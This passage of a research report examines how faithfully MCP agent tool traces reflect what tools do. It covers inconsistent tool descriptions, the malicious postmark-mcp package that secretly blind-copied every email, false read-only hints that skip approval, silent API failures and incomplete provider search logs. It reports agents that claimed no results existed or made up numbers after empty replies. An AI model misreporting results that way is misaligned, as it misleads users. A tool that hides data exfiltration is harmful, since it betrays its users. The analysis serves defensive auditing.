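The researchers used opposite prompts because a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. On 400 tools they checked by hand, the direct prompt alone found only 47.2% of the inconsistent ones. The reverse prompt alone found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The two prompts gave conflicting results for 153 of the tools.

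With all three steps, the checker was wrong about 8 of the 200 tools it had marked inconsistent and 5 of the 200 it had marked consistent. Shi and colleagues report this as 96.0% precision (the share of tools marked inconsistent that actually were) and 97.5% recall (the share of inconsistent tools it found).

The recall figure is too optimistic for real use, because about half of the hand-checked tools were inconsistent, compared with far fewer in the full collection. Among the hand-checked tools that the checker passed, 2.5% were actually inconsistent. The checker passed 15,123 tools in the full collection, so it probably missed about 380 inconsistent tools there and found roughly 83% of them. This estimate is based on five missed tools and could easily be off by a factor of two.

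### Results for 19,200 tools

The collection consists of Python servers from several MCP marketplaces. Some tools dropped out, mainly because 2,170 of them had no description at all.

| What Shi and colleagues counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 19,200, from 2,214 servers | |
| Usable pairs of description and code | 17,030 | 88.7% of tools |
| Inconsistent tools | 1,907 | 11.2% of usable pairs, 9.9% of all tools |
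| Servers with at least one inconsistent tool | 775 | 35.0% of servers |
| Tools with mainly an undeclared side effect | About 473 | 24.8% of inconsistent tools, 2.8% of usable pairs |

The last row matters most for traces. Shi and colleagues give the 24.8%, and the other two figures in that row follow from it. The most common subtype was overclaiming, which accounted for 35.4% of the inconsistent tools. An overclaiming tool does less than it promises, which can waste a call or mislead the agent but doesn't necessarily hide an effect.

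The 2.8% could be too low or too high. Each tool counts only under its main subtype, so a tool that mostly overclaims but also uploads data is not among the 473. But the 473 also include tools that merely use a lot of computing power, without sending data or changing anything outside the machine.

An agent with 50 tools picked at random from the usable pairs would have, on average, 1.4 tools whose main problem is an undeclared side effect. But the risk is uneven, because just 183 servers, each with at least three inconsistent tools, account for 60.3% of all inconsistent tools. Many agents would therefore have no such tool, and a few would have several.

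*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found 3,449 cases in which a parameter's description did not match the schema or the code. This count of cases can't be compared directly with the 11.2%, but it suggests that inaccurate descriptions are common outside Shi and colleagues' collection.

### The PDF converter and the order tool

One tool in the collection has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR," but its code uploads the file to an external service. A trace would show a file path going in and text coming out, as if the conversion had happened on the user's machine.

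A law firm converting a confidential contract would have no reason to expect an upload, and its trace would not show one. The developer could fairly argue that "local" describes the file and not the conversion, but that would not give the firm any warning.

Another tool submits orders to an exchange called MAX. According to its description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order directly. This mismatch is easier to detect from a trace, because an MCP server can ask the user a question through elicitation, a request that the host application relays and can record. If a trace contains an order but no such request, the server did not ask through MCP. Somebody would still have to compare the trace with the description to notice.

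A tool's developer may expect the host application to ask the user for approval, but many hosts don't. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined 41 open-source host applications and agent development kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. It also found a server that skips its own confirmation because its developer expects the client to handle it.

Neither case proves bad intent. Shi and colleagues note that inconsistencies can arise simply because developers change the code and forget the description.

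### What the source code cannot show

The study covers published Python code, so it excludes closed remote servers like the invoicing company's. Even for open-source servers, the researchers could trace a tool only as far as its first request to another company. Of the 7,562 sensitive operations they found, 3,606 were network calls. A thin wrapper around the invoicing company's API would be classified as consistent, whatever the company did with the invoice.

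Shi and colleagues also did not run the tools or weight them by use. The 473 tools might handle a large share of all MCP calls or almost none, because marketplaces list abandoned projects alongside popular ones.

A more basic limit is that a trace can omit an effect even when the tool's description declares it. If a tool described as "Emails an invoice to the client" does so, the study would count it as consistent, even though the trace would not show whether the email arrived. The 2.8% is therefore an estimate of how often descriptions leave out side effects, and traces will lack evidence of side effects much more often.

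### Tool annotations

MCP also lets a server describe a tool's behaviour with annotations, which include four yes-or-no hints. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) lists them with their default values:

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something and not just add to it | True |
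| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with outside systems | True |

The defaults assume the worst, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive.

Clients mainly use the hints to decide whether to ask the user before a call. VS Code, for instance, asks by default but not for tools marked read-only, so a tool falsely marked read-only would run without approval. The same is true of OpenAI's "read_only" filter.

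The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The server's operator writes the annotations, and the protocol does not check them against the code. When developers first discussed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification leaves each client to decide how much weight to give annotations. According to a Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

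Some hints that mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive are wrong. Yao and colleagues identified 269 destructive tools in a sample from the official MCP registry. They calculated that if every host application asked before using any tool without such a hint, the tool would still run without approval in about 5.4% of the combinations of tool and host application, because it has the hint and the server doesn't ask either. Including destructive tools that their automated search had missed raised this to at least 10.6%. Some of these hints may be defensible, since human reviewers judged a few of the supposedly destructive actions, such as renaming a project, to be reversible.

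Missing hints are much more common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no annotations on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers and found that only 26.0% had no annotations. But one publisher accounted for 45.0% of the whole sample and had filled in all four hints on every tool. Without that publisher, the share with no annotations was 47.2%.

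Even accurate warnings often have no effect. In 39 of the 41 host applications and development kits that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the user was asked for approval.

Even accurate hints would not reveal the blind copy. "send_invoice" changes something, contacts outside systems and is unsafe to repeat, so its operator should mark it as not read-only, open-world and not idempotent. Those values are correct whether the email goes to one person or two.

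### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a real package did what the invoicing server does in the example. Postmark, an email service, had released an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone else published a copy on npm as "postmark-mcp". According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club.

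Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* shows what the genuine server returned after sending an email. Since the fake package was a copy apart from the added line, a trace of the studio's invoice would probably have looked like this:

```
call:   sendEmail
        to:         accounts@client.example
        subject:    Invoice INV-1047
        textBody:   (the text of the email)

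reply:  Email sent successfully!
        MessageID:  (Postmark's number for the message)
        To:         accounts@client.example
        Subject:    Invoice INV-1047
```

Everything in this reply is true. Postmark did send the email, the client was a recipient, and the message number was presumably genuine. But the reply omits the other recipient, so neither a signed receipt nor a comparison of the tool's definition before and after the update would have exposed the change.

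The package used its users' own Postmark accounts, so users could check their mail logs for the extra recipient. Koi advised them to search for blind copies to giftshop.club.

Koi found the added line by examining the package rather than a trace. Its automated scanner flagged a suspicious change in behaviour in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the cause on line 231. Koi sells this kind of scanning, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but others confirmed the main facts. Postmark said that the package was not its own and secretly copied emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists version 1.0.16 as the first malicious one.

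The damage is much less certain. Koi started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 20% were in active use, and arrived at about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls these figures guesses. Only the download count was measured, and a download may be an automated copy or a test that never sends an email.

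The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, so Koi's "every week" seems to describe about one week. It also reported that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released version 1.0.16 on September 17. If those dates are right, the 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days, which does not fit Koi's account of a tool that earned users' trust over months. Nobody has published a count of the emails that went to the attacker.

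The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove copies already installed. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the added line out.

Postmark has since published an official package, and all 24 of its tools have read-only, destructive and idempotent hints. The package also labels its requests so that Postmark's logs show which MCP client made them. These labels are probably more useful to an investigator than the hints, because they link an agent to a record of what was sent. But they would not expose another fake package, since anyone who copies the official one can copy its labels.

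### What would settle the question for remote servers

Nobody has made a comparable measurement for remote servers. Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from thousands of them but did not call any tools, so their data cover what operators declare but not what the servers do.

The 2.8% figure for open-source Python servers may not apply to commercial servers. It could be lower for them, since a company with paying customers has a reputation to protect and the money to keep its descriptions up to date. But such a company also has more reason to store and analyse its customers' data, and customers cannot read its code, so the figure could also be higher.

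Without help from operators, researchers could pick remote servers at random, sign up as ordinary customers, and connect each server to mail and storage accounts they control. They would give each server its own email addresses and documents, call its tools, and compare the accounts' logs with the tools' descriptions. Any logged change that a tool's description did not mention would be an undeclared side effect. If a stranger wrote to an address that only one server had received, the address would have leaked from that server or from a company it used.

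A test of 1,000 tools could measure a rate near 2.8% to within about one percentage point, or somewhat less precisely if the tools came from a small number of servers. But it would give only a minimum, because a server can keep a copy of an invoice for years without anyone outside noticing, and a dishonest operator might wait to misbehave until a customer has sent more than a few test messages.

Auditors would need access to the operators' systems to find stored copies. They would take a random sample of real calls and compare the tool's description with the code that ran, the server's outgoing requests and the data it stored. Attested execution could help confirm that the code they read was the code that ran. Operators who volunteer are likely to be careful, so a registry or a large host application would have to require the audit for a random selection of the servers it lists.

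The auditors would also need to know how often agents call each tool, which host applications already record in their traces. Researchers could then estimate the share of calls that have undeclared effects, which matters more to the studio than the share of tools that have them.

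## How often failures look like normal results

A caller who trusts a tool's description still needs the reply to show when something went wrong. Under its contract, "send_invoice" should return either the invoice or an error, and the studio can retry or warn its client only if it receives the error.

### Four places an error can appear

Suppose the mail service is down when the agent calls "send_invoice". The call involves two exchanges over the web, one between the studio and the invoicing company's server and one between that server and the mail service. The studio sees only its own exchange, so the server has to pass the bad news on. The error can appear in four places:

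| Place | What the studio would see | How the error can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status, the code on every web response | A code such as 503, "service unavailable" | The server returns 200 (success) and describes the failure in the body |
| Error object in JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses | An "error" in place of a result | The server picks the wrong error code, or the host application does not show the error to the model |
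| "isError" flag inside a result | The value "true" and an explanation | The server catches the failure and leaves the flag at "false" |
| Ordinary text | A sentence such as "Service under maintenance" | The model takes the sentence for an answer |

Under Model Context Protocol's specification, a JSON-RPC error means that something is wrong with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, or with the server. If the tool ran into trouble, for instance because an API it needs has failed, the server should return a result with the flag set to true. Here is a JSON-RPC error:

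```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: send_invoise" }
}
```

And here is a flagged result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "The mail service is not responding." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

A tool result flagged as an error is still a successful JSON-RPC reply, so monitoring software that checks only for JSON-RPC errors or failed HTTP requests will miss it. It will also miss errors that Anthropic's hosted search returns inside a successful HTTP response.

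Where a server reports an error also affects whether the model sees it. The specification says that clients should pass flagged results to the model so that it can correct itself, but only that they may pass on JSON-RPC errors. *Errors*, a Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript developers, goes further and says that the model never sees a JSON-RPC error. If the agent writes a date in the wrong format and the server answers with a JSON-RPC error, the model may never receive the information it needs to fix the date. A Model Context Protocol proposal therefore moved all argument validation failures into flagged results, and the July 2026 specification follows it.

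This helps the model but makes the flag less informative for someone reading a trace. A value of "true" can now mean either that the server rejected a malformed address before doing anything or that the mail service failed after accepting a message. The reader can tell only from the accompanying text whether a retry risks sending a duplicate invoice.

The host application can also produce an error itself, for example when a request takes too long. MCP assigns no standard code to such errors. Under MCP's draft text, developers should make them clearly distinguishable from errors sent by the server. The difference matters because the server may still send the email after the studio's host application has timed out.

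### Success reported after a failure

All of this assumes that servers follow the specification, and some do not. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 bug discussions from open-source MCP projects into 27 types of fault. One type, tool result propagation, includes cases where a server returns a success response even though the tool failed. Of 55 MCP developers surveyed, 67% had encountered this type, but it also covers missing and badly structured results, so the share who had seen a false success may be lower.

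The basic-memory server lets an agent search linked notes. Its "build_context" tool returned results for an address containing "part-of" but nothing for the same address with "part_of". The matching notes existed, but the server converted the two spellings differently. An agent using the underscore would have received a valid, empty reply and could reasonably have concluded that the user had no such notes.

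Servers also return errors of the wrong kind. In FastMCP, requesting a nonexistent prompt template raised a "not found" error, which the software then turned into a general internal error. The error showed the caller that the request had failed but not that the name was wrong, so the caller might have retried the same request. In another project, Archon, a web crawl kept running after its progress disappeared from the screen, so a user might well have assumed that it had failed and started it again.

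Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, found similar faults in 407 bug reports from Python projects. In five of the reports, about 1%, a tool logged an operation as successful without producing the intended effect. Bug reports are a poor way to count silent failures, though, because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it, and an empty search result is easier to miss than a crash.

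Both papers are therefore good evidence that servers report false successes, but only weak evidence of how often this happens. To measure the frequency, researchers need to call tools whose correct behaviour they can work out.

### Four calls to a people search

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, did this in August 2026 with commercial APIs. They sent queries through Monid, a gateway that gives agents access to many companies' APIs in one format. Four of their calls went to the same people-search service and differed only in how they expressed two filters:

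| Call | "employees_range" | "seniority" | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | vp | 28,417 |
| 2 | 51,200 | vice_president | 0 |
| 3 | 51-200 | vp | 160,884 |
| 4 | Left out | vp | 160,884 |

The service expects the abbreviation "vp" and a comma between the two ends of a range. All four calls returned HTTP status 200 and no error.

In call 2, the service did not recognise "vice_president" and returned nothing. An agent could easily conclude that no vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees, although call 1 found 28,417 of them.

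Call 3 is worse because a careful user might question an empty result, but a long list of real vice presidents looks normal. A hyphen is the usual way to write a range, but the service could not read it and ignored the filter. We know this because call 4, which had no range, returned the same number of results. If call 1 filtered correctly, only about 18% of the 160,884 people returned work at companies of the requested size.

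### How the comparison works

Nobody can tell from the reply to call 3 alone that the service dropped the filter. Li and colleagues' program therefore compares three versions of each query:

```
C:  the query without the parameter
A:  the query with a valid value for the parameter
B:  the query with an altered value
```

For the employee range, call 4 is C, call 1 is A and call 3 is B. The program treats two replies as the same if they have the same number of results and the same first five entries. It then classifies B:

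| Reply to B | Classification |
|---|---|
| The gateway or the vendor rejects the query | Honest error |
| Same as A | The vendor understood the altered value |
| Empty, although A was not | Silent empty result |
| Same as C | Silently dropped filter |
| Anything else | Silent reinterpretation of the value |

The altered values imitate what a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym, a capital letter or a different separator.

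Live databases make the comparison harder because their contents can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042. The program runs C twice and allows for any difference between the two replies. It also excludes a parameter if A and C give the same reply, because it couldn't then detect a dropped filter. This removed 42 of the 135 parameters. Some of those may be parameters that the vendor always ignores, so the study probably undercounts dropped filters.

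Another limit for the studio is that the method works only for tools that read data, because running "send_invoice" three times would send three invoices.

### Written rules and checkable rules

After exclusions, Li and colleagues were left with 219 altered queries covering 71 parameters from 27 vendors. They compared two ways of telling callers which values a parameter accepts. A machine-checkable rule is in the tool's schema, for example as a list of allowed values, so software can enforce it. A prose-only rule is in the description, where only a person or a model can read it.

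Leaving out the altered values that vendors understood, the results were:

| Kind of rule | Queries | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | 111 | 0 |
| Prose-only | 61 | 44 (72%) |

This large difference doesn't show that vendors with better schemas report failures more reliably, because Monid's own validator rejected 110 of the 111 machine-checkable queries before they reached a vendor. The experiment shows that a validator catches bad values when it has a rule to enforce, and that many vendors fail silently when a bad query reaches them.

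The 72% is also less precise than it looks. The paper's breakdown by vendor adds up to 64 silent failures among 82 prose-only queries, or 78%, perhaps because it includes queries that the main count excludes. Three vendors account for 35 of those 64 failures, so a different choice of vendors could have given quite a different percentage. None of the machine-checkable queries failed silently in either count.

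All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, the company that runs the gateway. They disclose this and argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favourable to Monid. I think the findings also favour Monid, because they show its gateway's validator catching nearly every error.

They also released every query with an identifier that lets outsiders look up the original reply, which makes the results easier to trust.

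The 72% applies only to calls that send a value the vendor does not expect, not to all API calls. To see how often rules appear only in prose, Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a machine-checkable rule. Many of the others presumably need none; a field for a person's name, for example, can hold almost anything. But 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

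### What agents did with an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 language models. One service had a "department" filter described as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The filter accepted "hr" but returned nothing for "human_resources", and the researchers found no term for engineers that it accepted. In all 88 attempts, the models failed to choose an accepted value. With two filters whose descriptions gave the accepted values more fully, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

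In 94 of the longer runs, the agent ended with an empty result. It tried another filter value in 11 of these runs but never recovered. For information security staff, the accepted value was "it", but the models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". One model looking for engineers removed the filter, received 42,619,384 results, and then tried "technology".

In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of the runs, the agent made up a number. Most answers included some caution, so the agents didn't always repeat the tool's result blindly. But a user who reads that the database may be limited still can't tell that the query used the wrong word.

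A trace of these runs would correctly record the query, the empty reply and the agent's answer, but an investigator would need to know the vendor's vocabulary to spot the mistake.

### A one-line repair

The repair was to move the accepted values into the schema. Suppose the invoicing company also offers a tool that lists invoices by status, and describes the status like this:

```json
"status": {
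  "type": "string",
  "description": "Invoice status, e.g. 'paid'."
}
```

An agent looking for late payments might send "overdue", receive an empty list and tell the studio that every client has paid. The company could prevent this by listing the values:

```json
"status": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["draft", "sent", "paid", "past_due"]
}
```

Listing a filter's allowed values shows the model that it should send "past_due" and lets a validator reject "overdue". When Li and colleagues listed the values for the "department" filter, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Across all the filters they tested this way, the models sent a value outside the list in only 3 of 395 calls.

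Error messages also affect whether an agent can correct itself. Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and listed the allowed values, but when a vendor rejected a query, the whole message was "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

Some filters without a list of accepted values don't have this problem. In tests with two more vendors, no call returned a silent empty result. One vendor's language filter had no documented values, but every model used the standard codes, such as "en" for English, and those worked.

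The other vendor's car search described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. In tests that asked for certified cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible results of the wrong kind. The three-call comparison cannot detect this, because "used" is a valid value and the filter works, so somebody has to compare the query with what the user asked for. Listing all the values in the schema fixed this as well.

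### Explicit errors and wrong values

An agent has less reason to suspect a plausible wrong value than an empty result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026), Kraishan tested whether agents notice when a tool returns such a value. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark, with simulated services such as travel booking, a file system and share trading.

Kraishan inserted one of four faults into a run:

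- A time-out error.
- An error saying that the tool was no longer available.
- An error rejecting a parameter, as if somebody had renamed it.
- A normal-looking result with wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

The experiment tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. They completed 1,920 trials. In 226, the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault, which left 1,694 for analysis. Another language model read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

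| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| A wrong value in the right format | 374 | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |

The three kinds of explicit error had almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%. The agents seem to have reacted more to the presence of an error message than to the details of the fault.

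The 58.8% probably overstates how often the agents noticed wrong values. They also complained about 26.8% of correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values may have been coincidence. If coincidental complaints were equally common for wrong values, the agents really noticed about 44% of them. On the other hand, agents that noticed a problem but didn't mention it were counted as missing it. The judging model agreed with a human reader in 85.9% of the cases that both had labelled. With only 24 tasks, the 58.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 71%.

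Reasoning did not help the models handle faults. The reasoning model in each pair treated a smaller share of faults as problems than its non-reasoning sibling did, by 9.3 percentage points on average. It was more likely to change its next action, but no more likely to reach the same outcome as a run without faults. These are older models, so the best current ones may do better.

Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. With a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run, compared with 63.3% when Kraishan repeated a clean run. But this measure covers only what the agent changed, not what it told the user. An agent that reads a wrong account balance can pass it on to the customer without changing anything in the bank's system.

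### Asking the agent to check

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent to check its results. In 480 of the trials, Kraishan added an instruction telling the two Claude models to compare each tool result with what they had expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary version and 2.5 points for the thinking version, but neither change was statistically significant. For wrong values alone, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested only one sentence on one pair of models, so a better instruction might still work.

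A separate check may be more promising. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe IBM software that uses a language model to review each tool reply against the user's question. The software checks for replies such as "Service under maintenance" that arrive with a success code, and classifies the tool's task as fully, partly or not accomplished. By one measure, adding this review nearly doubled the number of database queries an agent completed fully or partly.

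Wright and colleagues measured completed tasks, not how many silent errors the reviewer found. The reviewer can recognise a maintenance notice because the text itself shows the failure. It would have much less evidence of an error in the example of the 160,884 vice presidents, and none in "Invoice INV-1047 sent."

### An audit of scientific tools

Replies can also be incomplete without being wrong. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (September 2026), Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan audited ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connect agents to scientific databases. Each tool wraps a database's API, so information can go missing in the API, in the wrapper or when the agent reads the reply.

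The audit had three stages:

1. A coding agent read the documentation and bug reports for 63 databases and similar resources, looking for differences between what the website, the API and the wrapper offered.
2. The researchers turned the suspected gaps into test queries, which another agent ran through ToolUniverse. If a query seemed to confirm a gap, they ran four more.
3. Two of the researchers checked the results for 15 of the resources by hand, repeating the calls through both the API and ToolUniverse.

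There were 91 confirmed failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 came from the API, 25 from the wrapper, and 11 from the underlying database or the agent's interpretation. The source of the other three could not be determined.

When a study on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical studies, has no posted results, the website displays "No Results Posted". The wrapper instead returns a success status and an empty list of outcomes, so an agent can't tell whether the study has no results or the tool failed to retrieve them. A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries, and an agent may present those as the complete set.

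Agents also misread complete replies. One agent mistook a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, for a raw count. The score is −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where *q* measures how likely a finding is to be a false alarm, so 500 means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰.

The researchers tested only suspected gaps, so their 91 failures in 198 cases do not mean that 46% of calls to these tools fail, and they warn against treating the proportion as typical. Their definition of failure also includes website features that have no API, where there may be no call that could falsely appear to succeed. The audit is more useful for showing where information was lost, which was mostly before the reply reached the agent.

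### What better logs would show

Suppose the studio could see every span inside every tool, including the requests to upstream services and their full replies. Some silent failures would become obvious, but others would still look like successes:

| Failure | What the full trace would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service fails and the server replies "sent" | An error on the request to the mail service | Better logging, or an honest "isError" flag |
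| The server queues the invoice and never sends it | No request to the mail service | Better logging and a check for the missing step |
| An API returns status 200 with a maintenance notice | Success, with the notice in the recorded reply | A proper error code |
| A wrapper leaves out a field that the API returned | The field in the API's reply but not in the tool's result | Better logging, then a corrected wrapper |
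| A vendor ignores a filter it cannot read | Success at every step | Listed values and an error for anything else |
| A vendor returns nothing for an unknown term | Success at every step | Listed values and an error for anything else |
| The model asks for "used" cars because the list is incomplete | Success at every step | A complete list of values |

Logging helps when one part of the system receives evidence of a failure but doesn't pass it on. The invoicing company's server received the mail service's error, so the server's log can contain it. In the ToolUniverse audit, the 25 wrapper failures are the most likely to show up in logs, because a log could record both the API's reply and the wrapper's shorter version of it. Ordinary spans would not be enough, since they usually record that a request succeeded but not everything it returned.

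The 52 API failures and a dropped filter are harder to find in a log. In call 3 of the people search, a complete trace would show a request with the range "51-200", a status of 200 and 160,884 results, with every span marked as successful. The vendor's software could log that it had discarded the range, but a programmer who thought to do that could have returned an error instead.

An output schema doesn't solve this either. MCP requires structured results to match the schema if the server publishes one, and recommends that clients check them. But zero is a perfectly valid number of results, and so is 160,884. The reply would have to state which filters the vendor used:

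```json
"structuredContent": {
  "count": 160884,
  "applied_filters": { "seniority": "vp" },
  "ignored_filters": ["employees_range"]
}
```

Only the vendor can fill in these fields reliably. Until it does, a caller can repeat an important search without the filter. If the number of results stays the same, the filter may have done nothing. If an empty result turns into thousands, the filter value may have been wrong. This check takes one extra call and doesn't require access to any logs.

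The studio cannot use that trick for "send_invoice". None of these studies measured how often a real tool reports an email, payment or other change that never happened. Li and colleagues called only tools that read data, and Kraishan's wrong values did not affect the simulated services themselves. A researcher could measure this rate by sending invoices to test inboxes through many services and counting the ones that arrive.

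## How complete the providers' own records are

A studio that cannot rely on a tool's description or its reply can still ask for the provider's records. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could record every page their hosted tools open and every file those tools read, but customers can use only the records that the provider keeps and shares.

### Pages logged and pages cited in spring 2025

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the web pages listed in providers' search logs with the pages cited in the answers. It used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, produced by 11 search models from three companies. The data came from LMArena, a website where people put the same question to two models and compare the results.

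| | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Google (Gemini) | Perplexity (Sonar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages logged | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median pages logged but not cited | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page logged | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

A developer who kept only the citations would have lost about half the pages in a typical Sonar log and all of them in a typical Gemini log. Citations are also a poor way to estimate how many pages a model looked up. When two models answered the same question, each extra page in a model's log came with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model.

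Gemini's 92% may be too high, because some answers counted as having no citation may have had one outside the answer text. Strauss and colleagues counted links and numbered references in the text, while Google's API can return citations as separate data that the developer has to display.

The study also counts every logged page as read by the model, but a search engine returns a short extract of each page, and a model may answer from the extracts alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations the same search results and found that they answered 2.6% to 76.0% of test episodes without opening any page, depending on the configuration. Answers based only on extracts cited a source unfaithfully 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the page it cited. An investigator therefore needs to know which pages the model opened as well as which ones the search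 returned.

### Why GPT-4o's record matched its citations

GPT-4o usually cited every page in its log, which is the best result in the table. Strauss and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trimmed the logs and mostly disclosed the pages that the model went on to cite.

Part of Strauss and colleagues' evidence is that 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its own logs. If the model found those pages by searching, the logs were incomplete. But the researchers acknowledge that it could have reproduced the addresses from its training, so there would have been no visit to log.

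The publication dates of the missing pages would help decide between the two explanations. A model's training data cannot include the address of a news article published after the training ended, so any such article among the 7% would almost certainly have come from a search.

The close match between logs and citations is stronger evidence than the 7%. A model that searches the web would normally find some pages it doesn't use, as Gemini and Sonar did. In limited testing, Strauss and colleagues also saw far more website visits in OpenAI's own interface than in the API data. In *Getting the real sources from API*, a spring 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer similarly complained that the API returned only the addresses that appeared in the answer, while ChatGPT seemed to show more.

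There may be a simpler explanation than trimming. The names of the GPT-4o models in the study suggest that they were OpenAI's search preview models, which developers used through an older interface called Chat Completions. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a project that tests web tools for agents, examined one of these models and found no list of consulted pages and no entry for the search itself. If the LMArena data came through this interface, the GPT-4o "log" was probably just the list of citations, so it would match the answer.

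This would also cast doubt on the finding that GPT-4o didn't search for 24% of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Web search* guide, the search models in Chat Completions always search before responding. Agent Ecosystem Testing reported that its model skipped the search for a simple fact in two of three runs, but it could not observe this directly because the response had no search entry. An answer with no listed pages could mean that the model didn't search, or that it searched and the API returned no record of the search.

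Strauss and colleagues are therefore very probably right that developers received an incomplete record, but their data can't show whether OpenAI removed pages from a fuller log or never built a log for this interface.

### A standard search trace

To make such records comparable, Strauss and colleagues propose that every provider return a standard trace of each search. It would contain a span for each step, from the query and the retrieval of pages to the ranking and the final citations. Two fields would travel from the retrieval step to the API response:

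- "llm.retrieval.ids" would identify each page, for example with a hash of its address.
- "llm.retrieval.scores" would hold the relevance score or rank that the search system gave each page.

A developer could then list every page the system retrieved, check which ones the answer cited, and see whether it left out any highly ranked pages. Existing monitoring tools can store these fields, so adopting the fields should take little work.

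The proposal is mainly about paying publishers, who need to know how often a model uses their pages. One of the five researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media, so the group has some interest in the outcome. The records would also help a company investigating a wrong answer, but it needs more than a page's address. If a government page listed the wrong VAT rate on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, a hash of the address would be the same on both days. Strauss and colleagues also allow a hash of the file itself, which would let the company check whether a saved copy of the page is the version the model received.

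Like any record that an operator writes about itself, though, a standard trace would not reveal a page that the provider had left out.

### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI's newer Responses interface offers an optional list of sources, which OpenAI calls "the complete list of URLs the model consulted", but the list has no relevance scores or hashes. OpenAI shut down the GPT-4o search preview models on July 23, 2026, so nobody can repeat the 2025 measurement on the same systems.

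OpenAI still offers search in Chat Completions through a newer model, but states that this model does not support complete source lists. A company that replaced its old GPT-4o search model with this one and changed nothing else would still have only citations in its traces.

It is also unclear what "consulted" means, because the same guide describes the list as all URLs retrieved during a search, which could include pages the model never opened. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* reports a small test of the Responses interface in which the list held exactly 12 sources in all six runs that compared low and high settings for the amount of search context. A constant 12 looks more like a fixed number of search results than a count of pages the model chose to read.

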